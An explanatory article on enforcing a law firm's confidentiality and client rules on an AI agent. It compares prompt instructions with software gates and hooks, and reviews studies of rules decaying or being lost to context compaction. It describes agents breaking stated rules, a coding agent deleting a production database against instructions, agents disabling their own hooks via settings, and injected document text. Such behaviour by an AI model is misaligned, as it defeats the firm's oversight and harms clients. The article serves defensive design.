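# Binding an AI agent to a law firm's policies: enforced rules, prompt instructions and how each fails

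## What rules does a law firm want its AI agent to follow?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and acts through software tools. Law firms have begun to give agents work that junior lawyers and assistants do, such as searching a client's files, researching a point of law, drafting a document, or sending it to someone. Anyone who does this work at a law firm must follow rules. The profession's regulators wrote some of them, courts add others case by case, clients put many in their contracts, and the firm has its own.

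A firm can write such a rule into the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or it can build the rule into the software around the model so that a forbidden action does not run. The better choice for a given rule depends on what the agent does during a job and exactly what the rule requires.

### From a request to a tool call

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a folder or send an email, so an agent also needs ordinary software to carry out the actions specified in the model's output. Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to summarise the termination clauses in a client's supply contracts and email the summary to the partner in charge. The job runs roughly as follows.

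1. The software assembles a body of text for the model. It contains the firm's standing instructions, a description of each available tool (search the files, open a document, send an email) and the lawyer's request.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to use one of those tools. Here it is a search of the client's files for supply agreements.
3. The software runs the search and appends the results to the text.
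4. The model receives the longer text and produces the next call, to open the first contract on the list. The software appends the contract.
5. The cycle continues, perhaps for dozens of rounds, until the model produces a closing message to the lawyer. By then one of the calls has sent the email.

The standing instructions in the first step are the system prompt, the text that the deploying organisation gives a model before the user's messages. A firm might include a line such as "never send client documents outside the firm". That line is a prompt instruction, a rule that the model receives as text and may or may not follow.

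The system prompt, the lawyer's request, the search results and every contract the agent has opened must all fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. A rule in a partner's memory or in a PDF on the intranet has no effect on the agent unless somebody puts it into the window or builds it into the software.

Between the second and third steps, the model has output a request for an action, but the action has not happened yet. The firm can block the action at this point, whatever the model's text contains.

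In *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, Walker uses a badly drafted clause to show how agents differ from earlier tools. When a model only drafts the clause, the error is an inconvenience, because a lawyer reads the draft before the client does. An agent can draft the same clause, update the contract and email it to the client without a lawyer reading it first. Walker says the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other systems, has sped up the shift from these tools to agents. One agent can now retrieve a document, analyse it and pass the result to another agent, and the chain can end in an action without any human involvement.

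Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, draws a similar line in its post *Four Questions to Evaluate Your Firm’s Agent Governance* (2026). It suggests that many firms may let agents research, summarise and prepare first drafts without interruption. It lists other actions as natural points for a lawyer's review, including sending communications outside the firm, updating systems of record and finalising documents. Each of these actions is a tool call or a short series of them, so a firm can at least identify where it wants a lawyer to step in.

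### How many firms use agents

A Harvey blog post says that 68% of law firms and in-house legal teams are already deploying AI agents, and credits the figure to RSGI, a research and advisory firm. The post omits several details reported in Legal IT Insider's *RSGI’s second Harvey report shows jump in adoption* (2026). Harvey commissioned the research, though RSGI carried it out independently, the respondents were Harvey's customers, and the 68% are those deploying agents based on Harvey. RSGI drew on 87 respondents between April and June 2026, so the figure represents fewer than sixty organisations. Harvey's own download page for the study, *The Accelerating Impact of Legal AI*, does describe it as research with Harvey customers.

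A much broader survey found a much lower number. Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) surveyed 1,514 people in law, tax, risk and government across 27 countries in October and November 2025. Among the law firm respondents, 16% said their organisation already used agentic AI, defined in the survey as AI that can autonomously complete multi-step tasks. Another 19% were planning to use it, 30% were considering it and 35% had no plans. Generative AI in general was already in use at 41% of law firms.

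This survey has its own bias. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI too, supplied the contact lists, and screened out people unfamiliar with AI, which probably raised the numbers. Some of the gap between 16% and 68% may be real growth in the half-year between the two surveys, but most of it almost certainly comes from asking one vendor's customers about that vendor's product.

Surveys of generative AI as a whole are a poor measure of agent use, because they count chat windows and agents alike. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that 94% of the more than 500 firms in the International Legal Technology Association's 2026 survey were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80% a year before. Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare* reports that 39% of firms in the 2025 survey had done no more than follow agentic AI. About one law firm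 in six probably used agents in late 2025, and the share has probably risen since.

Firms are also uneasy about generative AI. Ambrogi notes that it entered the 2026 survey's list of security challenges for the first time, in second place behind user behaviour. Yet many firms have few rules for an agent to follow. In a survey by 8am, a company that sells software to law firms, 43% had no AI governance policy.

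### The layers of rules

**Professional conduct rules** bind every lawyer. In the United States, the American Bar Association publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and each state adopts its own version. Model Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing any information relating to the representation of a client, whatever its source and whether or not it is secret. Disclosure is allowed only if the client gives informed consent (agreement after the lawyer has explained the risks and alternatives), if the disclosure is implicitly authorised to carry out the work, or if one of a short list of exceptions applies. The rule also requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure and unauthorised access.

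Model Rules 1.7 to 1.10 deal with conflicts of interest. Under Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict when one client's interests are directly adverse to another's, or when there is a significant risk that the lawyer's duties to someone else will materially limit the work for a client. Clients can consent in writing to many such conflicts if the lawyer reasonably believes each client will still get competent and diligent representation. Among other things, Rule 1.8 bars a lawyer from using a client's information to that client's disadvantage without consent. Rule 1.9 extends duties to former clients. Rule 1.10 applies most of one lawyer's conflicts to every lawyer in the firm, even those who have never met that lawyer.

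None of these rules applies directly to software. An agent has no licence to lose, and a lawyer who delegates work to it remains responsible for that work and must supervise it.

**Court orders** also impose rules, which differ from case to case. In litigation, each side hands over documents it would rather keep private, and the court can issue a protective order that limits who may see them and for what purpose. Some orders let only the opposing party's lawyers, not the party itself, read the most sensitive documents. A firm may store these documents in a folder next to its own client's, and an agent that searches both folders will retrieve whatever matches the query.

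**Outside counsel guidelines** are a client's written terms for the law firms it hires. They cover staffing, billing, data and, increasingly, AI. One clause, which Law Insider's *Legal Research Guidelines* finds in 21 contracts, requires prior approval for research "in excess of three (3) hours in the aggregate on any one particular issue". Computerised research counts towards the total, and the client will not pay for unapproved work. A United States federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 719.44 What categories of costs require advance approval?*, requires "advance written approval" before the government will consider reimbursing certain costs of retained counsel.

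Other clauses cover communication, staffing and conflicts of interest. The University of California requires that its own lawyers be "kept current on all developments" and take part in all decisions about tactics and strategy. Company guidelines from UTCLE, a provider of continuing education for lawyers, make staffing changes subject to "prior approval of the Company Counsel". Under these guidelines, the company will generally not waive a conflict where the firm would represent another party in litigation against it.

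Thomson Reuters Institute found that 41% of law firms had heard from some clients that they should use AI on the client's work and from others that they should not. A single firm-wide setting cannot satisfy both groups, so the rule has to be set for each matter, meaning one piece of work for one client, with its own files, team and number. Raconteur, a business publication, advises in-house lawyers to add further terms, including which AI tools the firm must disclose, an audit trail that records reviewers, and a list of work that only a human may do. Its one interviewee, a Thomson Reuters executive, expects some clients to accept a memo that an AI drafts and a person reviews, but not to let an agent file a motion.

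**Firm policy** adds further rules. The sample policy in Texas Bar Practice's *Law Firm Acceptable Use Policy for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* prohibits "generating legal advice or filings without attorney review" and "processing or sharing confidential client data with unapproved or unsecured AI systems". Under the Professional Liability Fund's guidance for Oregon lawyers, *Generative AI Policy Development Guidelines for Law Firms* (2026), firms should decide whether to prohibit or limit generative AI for tasks such as legal research and client advice.

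Under a sample policy from the IARDC, the body that disciplines lawyers in Illinois, a client may restrict or prohibit generative AI on its matters by written notice, and the firm then records that preference prominently in the client's file. The policy exempts system-wide tools such as document management and email filtering, so it is arguable whether the exemption covers an agent built into the document management system. A note in the file informs the people who read it, but for an agent, somebody must also add the restriction to its context window or to the software that handles its tool calls.

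**The lawyer's instruction** is the last and most local layer, and consists of whatever the lawyer types for the job at hand, such as "use only these three contracts" or "do not contact the client yet". A lawyer can generally use an instruction to make the other layers stricter. Under the same Illinois policy (the IARDC sample), the responsible attorney can require written consent where the firm would not, and the attorney's "judgment shall control" on that question. A lawyer cannot use an instruction to loosen a court order or a duty to a client.

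Rules in a higher layer usually override those in a lower one, and the main exception is client consent. A client can release the firm from much of its duty of confidentiality to that client, so a document in a lower layer can relax a rule in a higher one. But the client cannot release the firm from a protective order or from duties it owes to others.

### Alder and Birch

Suppose a law firm acts for Alder, a company that wants to buy a business that is up for sale (Matter 101), and also for Birch, a rival bidder (Matter 202). Each client knows about the other and has given informed consent, on the understanding that the firm separates the two teams with an ethical wall, which keeps one matter's confidential information from people working on another. The lawyers on the Alder team have an AI agent that can search the firm's documents, research the law, write drafts, send email and file papers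 with courts and authorities. The firm wants the agent to follow five rules.

| | Rule | Layer | Where the agent could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The Alder team may not see Birch's files. | Conduct rules, and the terms of both clients' consent | Searching and opening documents |
| R2 | Bid information goes only to Alder's named deal team. | Outside counsel guidelines | Sending email, sharing documents |
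| R3 | Research beyond three hours needs Alder's written approval. | Outside counsel guidelines | Continuing to research |
| R4 | The firm files nothing until a lawyer has checked every citation. | Firm policy | Filing |
| R5 | The firm must tell Alder promptly of material developments. | Conduct rules and outside counsel guidelines | Sending no message when one is due |

All five rules closely resemble the real clauses. R3 closely follows the research clause in Law Insider's collection and adds the written form that the federal regulation requires. R4 is narrower than the Texas sample, which requires an attorney to review a filing but doesn't describe what the attorney must look at. R5 is narrower than the University of California's version because it covers only material developments, while the university's covers all of them. Alder gets fewer emails as a result, but someone has to judge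 which developments are material.

A single request can involve all of these rules. Suppose an associate on the Alder team asks the agent to find out how competition authorities have treated similar deals, finish the draft submission to the authority, file it and let the client know. The agent first searches the firm's documents. The most relevant one may well be the submission that the Birch team wrote last week for the same target, and an unrestricted search tool would return it first (R1). The research then exceeds the limit (R3). It also turns up a report that the authority has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, which Alder would certainly want to know (R5). The draft cites eleven earlier decisions that no lawyer has looked up (R4). Finally, the agent addresses its email to a general Alder mailing list that includes two managers outside the deal team (R2).

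The associate did nothing unusual and mentioned no rule in the request. The rules also conflict slightly, because R5 favours a quick message and R2 limits who may receive it. An agent that stops sending email whenever it is unsure would follow R2 but break R5.

### What "policy binding" means

Policy binding means enforcing a stated rule on an agent with a check outside the model. The software blocks an action that breaks the rule or holds it for approval. In the Alder case, a binding for R4 could hold every filing until the system has a record that a lawyer checked the citations, no matter how many times the model makes the tool call to file.

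"Binding a policy" has no settled meaning in legal practice. A lawyer may think first of insurance, where it means putting the cover into force. The closest established use is in access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may open or change what. There, it means attaching a policy to a user or resource. For example, an administrator can attach the policy "may read, may not edit" to a group of people or a folder.

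R1 fits that older sense well because it concerns one group of people and one set of files. R3 fits it badly because whether the next hour of research is allowed depends on how many hours the team has already spent on the issue and whether Alder has approved more, which are not properties of the user or the folder. The wider definition covers both rules. It excludes a rule that exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, however firmly worded, because nothing outside the model checks the tool call before it is carried out.

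## How does an enforced rule differ from an instruction in the prompt?

R2 limits bid information to Alder's named deal team. The firm can write this rule into the system prompt or attach it to the email tool. Suppose the deal team has four members, and Alder's general mailing list, Alder Project, reaches those four and the two managers outside the team. The agent has summarised the competition authority's likely objections to the bid and is about to email the summary to the client.

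### The same email twice

In the first run, the system prompt contains the line "Send bid information only to members of Alder's deal team." The model receives that line together with the associate's request, a dozen retrieved documents and a long draft. It then calls the email tool with Alder Project as the recipient. The model may well have taken the rule into account, because the list's name suggests the deal team and nothing in the context window shows who is on it. The email tool doesn't check R2, so it sends the message to six people. The agent then tells the associate that it has updated the client.

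*NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into software checks, describes this as the characteristic way prompt rules fail. The agent finishes the visible task but breaks the policy along the way, and the tool carries out the call without returning an error. The associate gets a success message and would have to look up the mailing list to discover the leak.

In the second run, the model produces the same tool call, but the firm has put a gate in front of the email tool. A gate is software that examines a proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. This gate works in four steps.

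1. The gate receives the name of the tool and the arguments of the call: recipients, subject, text and attachments.
2. It looks up the approved addresses in the record for Matter 101 and finds four.
3. It compares each recipient with those four. Alder Project is not among them, so the gate blocks the call. It does not need to know who is on the mailing list.
4. It writes an entry in a log and returns a reason to the model, with the four approved addresses.

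The model can then produce a second call with the right recipients, which the gate allows. The client gets the summary after a delay of a few seconds.

Some agents already come with gates of this kind. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets users attach small programs called hooks to the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends hooks for blocking specific commands and says that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for something that must never happen. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a hook can deny a call, ask the user about it or let it through. If hooks disagree about a call, the strictest decision applies.

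| | R2 as a sentence in the prompt | R2 as a gate on the email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rule sits | In the context window, as text among other text | In software outside the model, with the approved addresses in the matter record |
| Who decides | The model, which also proposes the email | The gate, using a list that a lawyer approved |
| When the check happens | At no fixed point, and possibly never | After every proposed email and before it leaves |
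| What follows a breach | The email goes out | The gate blocks the email or holds it for a lawyer, and the model receives the reason |
| What record remains | The conversation and the sent email | A log entry for every attempt, with recipients, rule and decision |

An enforced rule and a prompt instruction also differ in where the facts come from. Suppose the model writes that one of the two managers joined the deal team yesterday, perhaps from a careless line in an email, or with no source at all. In the first run, that claim is enough for the agent to send the email. The gate that *NOMOS* describes relies only on facts from real tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's own claims. A law firm might want to be stricter and accept only the matter record, since an associate can also be wrong about the deal team.

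The gate enforces a slightly different rule from the one Alder wrote. R2 is about bid information, which the gate cannot detect by comparing addresses. The simple gate therefore applies to every email the agent sends on Matter 101, so it also blocks a routine note to Alder's accounts department about an invoice. Blocking legitimate work like this is called over-blocking. The firm can reduce it by holding such emails for a lawyer to review, but this takes up the lawyer's time.

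### Strict or fuzzy, hard or soft, and where

R2 is precise about who may receive the email but vague about what counts as bid information. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) proposes three dimensions for sorting such rules.

The first dimension is how the policy is defined, from strict to fuzzy. A ban on a list of forbidden words is strict, while a ban on hateful speech is fuzzy. The second is how the policy is enforced, from soft to hard. Hard enforcement uses deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same inputs and don't use a model to decide. Soft enforcement relies on a language model or another machine-learning system, so nobody can guarantee the result. The third is where in the software enforcement happens, such as inside the model, at a tool, or in the server that connects the two.

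Soft enforcement is a reasonable match for a fuzzy policy in this scheme, because often nothing better exists. Baracaldo's example is a rule against sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree. Researchers still disagree about what sycophancy covers, and no deterministic check could detect it.

She criticizes developers for leaving strict policies to the prompt when a hard mechanism is available, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database, the live data of a running business, after being clearly told to change nothing. "Do not touch the production database" is about as strict as a rule can be, and ordinary access control has enforced such rules for decades. The precise half of R2 is the same kind of rule. If the firm has a list of four permitted addresses and only mentions it to the model, it has chosen soft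 enforcement where hard enforcement was possible.

Baracaldo suspects that developers make this choice because it is easy. Anyone can put any policy into a prompt, and the result at least looks like enforcement. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in products already in use and found that 5 depended on the model's own compliance, while none of the academic proposals did. It also found that how a rule is implemented depends largely on who wrote it. Rules from end users stay in ordinary language and depend on the model, whereas rules from developers reach deterministic software. The partner who agreed R2 with Alder is an end user in this sense, so R2 will stay in ordinary language and depend on the model unless somebody with administrator rights builds the gate.

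On the third dimension, Baracaldo warns against counting the same layer twice. Safety engineers often describe layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that one slice covers the gaps in another. A firm that adds a sterner sentence to the prompt, or switches to a model better trained to follow instructions, may shrink the holes in its one slice, but it needs a separate component to add a second.

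She also recommends dividing the work as older security systems do. An enforcement point intercepts the action, a decision point determines whether to allow it, and an information point stores the policies. For R2, the enforcement point would sit on the email tool and the approved addresses would be stored separately, so a paralegal could add a fifth member to the deal team without anyone changing the email software.

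Baracaldo's paper is a survey and an argument, with no new experiments. Her advice also assumes that the hard mechanism works, but a badly built one can fail too.

### What a security check has to satisfy

The idea of controlling a program with an external check is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and many of them could write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor" for these computers. Whenever a running program tried to access data, another program or a device, the monitor would check whether the program's user was authorised to do so.

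Anderson required the enforcement mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. The third condition was a response to the operating systems of the day, which contained more than 100,000 instructions. Most of that code had unlimited privileges, and nobody could validate all of it.

An AI agent resembles the programs Anderson had in mind because it acts for a user and nobody can be sure in advance what it will do. Anderson was guarding against a malicious user, while the agent in the Alder example only misread a mailing list. His conditions still apply well to agents, because a check that can withstand deliberate attack should also catch honest mistakes.

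To be always invoked, the check must cover every route by which bid information could leave. A check on the email tool alone would miss the agent sharing a document, sending a calendar invitation with the summary attached, or uploading a file to a site that outsiders can open. Anthropic's guide similarly warns that a hook that watches only the file-editing tools misses changes Claude makes to files through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

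Tamper-proofing means that the agent must not be able to alter the gate. In Claude Code, one line in a project's settings file can switch off ordinary hooks, so an agent with permission to edit that file could in principle remove its own gate. Hooks that an administrator sets in centrally managed settings keep running. A prompt instruction lacks this protection because every document the agent opens enters the same context window as the rule and can influence how the model applies it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which converts instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules, makes this its main argument for moving rules out of the prompt. Text that an attacker plants in a document may change what the model does, but it cannot override a policy evaluator that never takes that text as an instruction.

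The R2 gate is easy to keep small. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are short Python functions that check a tool call's arguments and the current state of a database, and one for R2 would need perhaps a dozen lines. A programmer could read it aloud to the partner responsible for Alder. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its response to a sentence depends on billions of numerical parameters.

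Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Two of them, "economy of mechanism" and "complete mediation", largely restate Anderson's requirements that the check be small and apply to every access. Under the second, they also warn about systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If a manager leaves Alder's deal team on Tuesday, a gate that still relies on Monday's check will let her keep receiving the bid.

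Under a third principle, "fail-safe defaults", a system should refuse access unless somebody has given permission, because people are more likely to notice a mistaken refusal than a mistaken permission. If the R2 gate uses a list of permitted addresses and a secretary leaves out one member of the deal team, the gate blocks the next email to that person, somebody complains, and the firm corrects the list within the hour. If the gate instead uses a list of forbidden addresses and the secretary leaves out one of the outside managers, an email to that manager goes through, everything appears to work, and the firm may never find out.

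*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes policy software that also blocks the agent's actions by default when the software hits an error. Security engineers call this failing closed, meaning that the system refuses an action unless it can establish that the action is allowed.

### Why 99% compliance is not enough

A model that usually follows its instructions may still break one over the course of a deal. Suppose it complies with R2 in 99% of the emails in which it could break the rule, and the Alder team's agent sends 200 such emails. If each decision is independent of the others, the chance that all 200 comply is

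0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.134, or about 87%. The expected number of breaches is two. At 99.9% compliance the chance of at least one breach falls to about 18%. To bring it below 1%, the model would have to comply about 99.995% of the time, which is one failure in 20,000 decisions.

The 99% compliance rate and the assumption that errors are independent are both illustrative. Real errors tend to cluster, because a misunderstanding early in a session can affect everything after it. Suppose the 200 emails come from 20 sessions of ten, and that in 1% of sessions every email is misdirected, while the other sessions have no errors. Average compliance is still 99% and the expected number of breaches is still two, but the chance of any breach drops to about 18%. Each failed session produces ten misdirected emails. A firm that mostly wants to avoid a first leak would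 prefer clustered errors, while one that cares about the total should be indifferent.

A deterministic check has no such error rate, because if it gets a case wrong, it gets it wrong every time. If the secretary has mistakenly typed an outside manager's address into the approved list, the gate will pass all 200 emails to him, and it will do the same next month.

For that one address, this is worse than one failure in a hundred. But the error is repeatable, so one test email to the manager's address exposes it and one correction removes it permanently. Testing a prompt instruction gives much weaker assurance. If the firm runs 200 trial emails and finds no breach, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 200 emails would almost certainly include a breach. The trials also apply only to the model and prompt tested, so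 the firm has to repeat them when either changes.

### A policy can look like code and still be text

Many firms already keep important templates under version control, which records who changed what and when. Doing the same for an agent's policies is sensible, but version control does not enforce them. The A2AS framework shows the difference clearly because it contains both enforced rules and prompt instructions.

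*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include people from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and JPMorganChase, proposes a set of security controls for agents. One of them is "codified policies", rules that engineers write in ordinary or specialised language, then version and test like program code. When the agent runs, the framework inserts these rules into the context window between labelled tags, and compliance then depends on the model's reasoning.

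Their example is an email assistant with three such rules: it must not modify or send emails, process emails labelled "Confidential", or process personal information. When a user asks for a weekly report, the email tool returns the contents of 1,337 emails and marks ten as carrying the label. The assistant replies that it has excluded those ten. But the model has already received the week's emails, and the only evidence of the exclusion is the assistant's statement. A gate on the email tool could have withheld those ten before they reached the model.

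Another A2AS control, "behaviour certificates", does act outside the model. A developer declares which tools, files and commands the agent may use, and software checks each call against the declaration. A certificate could easily enforce the email assistant's first rule, since an agent without permission to send email cannot send any, whatever the model produces. But the framework's worked example of an email attack assigns human review of messages to outside domains to the codified policies. That rule closely resembles R2, and in A2AS it reaches the model only as text.

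Neelou and colleagues list this weakness as a known limitation, which they call "security reasoning drift". Different models may interpret the same policy differently or follow only part of it. They answer that the controls back each other up, but this holds only where a certificate imposes the same restriction as the policy. They chose to write policies as text chiefly to avoid delays, outside components and changes to the agent's architecture. These are real advantages, but a firm shouldn't take a policy's version number as proof that it is enforced. The firm can ask the vendor which component stops a forbidden call if the model produces it anyway.

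### What the prompt does better

A partner can add R2 to a prompt in the time it takes to type it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls ordinary language "zero-friction to write". But a gate needs a programmer, a reliable list of addresses and somebody to keep the list current.

A prompt instruction can also express any rule, including the half of R2 that the gate had to leave out. A language model can often tell bid information, such as a valuation, from an invoice query. The instruction also covers routes that nobody thought to gate. If the firm has gated only email, an agent with R2 in its prompt may still leave the summary out of a calendar invitation. The gate will pass an email to the right four people with Birch's submission attached, but a model with the relevant rules in its context window has some chance of noticing the problem.

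The prompt also lets the model plan. If the context window contains R2 and the four names, the agent can address the email correctly at the first attempt. Without them, it produces the call to Alder Project, the gate blocks it, and the agent has to try again. One failed call does little harm, but an agent that learns its limits only from blocked calls may do an hour of work that depends on a step it cannot take, or look for another route to the same end.

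Telling the model about a policy can greatly reduce violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to provoke forbidden calls. The agent made such calls in over 98% of episodes without the policy and in roughly 13% to 15% with it. Most of that improvement came from giving the model information it had lacked. The remaining violation rate is still far too high for a rule like R2.

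Every line of prompt text takes up room in the context window, whether or not the current job needs it, and long lists of instructions make an agent less likely to follow the important ones. Anthropic advises keeping Claude Code's main instruction file under 200 lines and warns that the more instructions a user appends to the system prompt, the less strictly Claude tends to follow them.

Gates also add friction. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports this from field testing of formal enforcement, and treats balancing friction against usefulness as a critical challenge. But *Reason Less, Verify More* found that checks before execution can raise the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, because they stop wrong actions that the agent could not have undone. The misdirected Alder email is one such action. Once six people have read the summary, nothing the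 agent does later can complete the task as Alder wanted, but if the gate blocks the call, the agent can still send the email properly.

For R2, then, the firm has good reason to use both the prompt and the gate. The prompt names the deal team and explains what counts as bid information, and the gate compares the addresses. Baracaldo accepts prompts as guidance for the model's plans and objects only to treating them as enforcement. R5, the duty to tell Alder promptly of material developments, depends much more on the prompt. An agent breaks R5 by sending nothing, and a gate that checks proposed tool calls can't catch this because there is no call to check.

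## Why do agents break rules that are in their prompts?

The firm has to rely on the prompt for R5 and for the half of R2 that depends on what counts as bid information, so it needs to know when a model stops following instructions in its context window. Experiments from 2026 suggest four causes. A prohibition can lose its effect as a session gets longer. The agent's software can delete the rule when it shortens the session. Another instruction can contradict the rule. A document can also contain text that the model treats as an instruction or as permission.

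### Prohibitions fade in long sessions

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on a long troubleshooting job over 4,416 trials. The model helped engineers find out why a web application had lost a connection. On the second turn (a turn is one message and the model's response), it opened a policy file containing eight rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed written account of the incident, and a simple text search checked it against all eight rules.

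Mistral Large 3, a model from the French company Mistral AI, soon broke the ban on bullet points in most of its accounts. At turn 5, 22 of 30 accounts had no bullet points, but that fell to 10 at turn 16 and 6 at turn 25. Every one of those accounts contained the incident number.

| Rule given to Mistral Large 3 | Compliance at turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
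| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never write in the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage sums this up as prohibitions decaying while requirements persist, but the figures only partly support that. Mistral's compliance fell sharply on two of its five prohibitions, fell slightly on one and held steady on the other two. In Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also failed to follow one of the requirements more than half the time at every length. Google's Gemma 4 31B had only two violations in 363 trials, and nobody has established why. For eight of the 12 models, the data show only whether an account broke at least one rule, not which kind of rule it broke.

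The two rules that faded most are probably the ones that conflicted most with the final request. Models tend to produce bullet points and code blocks when asked for a long technical write-up, whereas they can easily avoid "however". If so, a firm should worry most about rules that prohibit what the agent does by habit. R2 may well be one, since the project mailing list is the obvious address for a project update.

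Gamage's preferred explanation is that the policy file competes with more and more other text for influence over each new word. Gamage also takes seriously, and cannot rule out, the explanation that the model copies its earlier responses. Each response that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy in the next one, but a response without bullet points gives it nothing to copy. Once the model has used a bulleted list, it may copy that too.

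When Gamage analysed context length and number of turns together, longer contexts predicted failure, while extra turns by themselves hardly did. With descriptions of 20 irrelevant cloud-computing tools in the context window, compliance with the bullet-point rule was already lower at turn 5, at 10% instead of 60% for Qwen and 50% instead of 73% for Mistral. The longest trials reached about 35,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), or very roughly 26,000 English words. An acquisition agreement with its schedules can be longer than that, so an agent on the Alder deal might reach this range by opening one document. A firm can at least avoid loading tools that the job doesn't need.

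All eight rules were about formatting, which made them easy to check by machine. Gamage argues that "never disclose" has the same structure as "never use bullet points", but notes that nobody has tested whether compliance with it fades at the same rate. Developers train models not to reveal passwords, so a rule against revealing them may hold up where a formatting rule does not. Training helps less with R2. Nothing in a model's training indicates that four people at Alder may read a summary and two of their colleagues may not, so the rule is nearly as arbitrary to the model as a ban on bullet points.

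If the result does carry over, the firm could easily miss the failure. Suppose the system prompt also tells the agent to put the matter number and a confidentiality notice on every email. Both could still appear on the two-hundredth email even though it went to the wrong person. A supervisor who saw the notice would assume the agent was following its instructions.

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before they lose their effect, at least every ten turns for Mistral and every seven for Qwen. This is easy to do and sounds sensible, but the experiment didn't test it in any of its three arms.

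### Compaction deletes the rule

When a long session has nearly filled the context window, the agent's software replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary, a process called context compaction. The summary is meant to let the agent continue its task, so it usually keeps the names of the open files and the next step, but it may leave out a rule that has not come up for an hour.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an assistant with a standing rule against emailing anyone outside the company. A user asks it to forward a draft contract to an external lawyer, and it refuses. The assistant then does a lot of other work, and the software compacts the session into a summary that omits the rule. When the user repeats the request, the same model sends the contract.

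To measure how often this happens, Chen built nine tasks. Each starts with a rule, continues with a stretch of harmless work and ends with a request that the agent can only fulfil by breaking the rule. A program then checks whether the agent's tool call contains what the rule forbids. Chen ran 1,323 episodes across seven models under various conditions. No model broke the rule while it was still fully in context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. Models that were never given the rule did what it forbids in 47% of episodes, so compaction brought back almost two thirds of the violations that the rule had prevented.

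The rate after compaction varied widely between models. It was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Each figure comes from only 27 episodes, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

The kind of rule mattered even more. After compaction, violations of organisational rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of safety norms, such as the one against disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by 6. Because of their training, models refuse many requests that would violate safety norms, whether or not a rule is in the context window. Nearly all of a law firm's rules for a particular matter are organisational, and training could not have taught a model the facts they depend on, such as who sits on Alder's deal team.

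Two further tests show that the missing rule caused the violations. In the first, GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the whole session in its context window. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary with the rule removed, and the violations stopped when he put the rule back into the same summary. In the second, Chen swapped the models that wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A firm comparing agents should therefore ask which model writes the summaries, since it may not be the model named on the product.

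During compaction, many systems leave the system prompt untouched and summarise the rest of the context window. Chen tested three models with the same organisational rules in four different places, and the rise in violations depended on where the rules were.

| Where the rule sat | A law firm example | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| System message, which compaction preserved | R2 in the firm's system prompt | 0 points |
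| User's standing instruction | "Do not contact the client yet" | 50 points |
| Stored memory | A preference that the agent saved from an earlier job | 45 points |
| Text returned by a tool | A client's AI restriction in the matter file | 33 points |

So R2 is safe from this failure if it sits in a system prompt that the software preserves. The lawyer's own instruction is the most exposed. An associate who types "do not contact the client yet" at 9 a.m. may reasonably expect it to hold until she lifts it, but by the afternoon the software may have dropped it while summarising the conversation, and she may see no sign of this on her screen.

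A simple remedy is for the software to keep a separate copy of each rule and re-insert it word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. It did not make the agents too cautious either, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in its original place. The method only works for rules that are written down, so it cannot preserve an unwritten understanding between the partner and the client.

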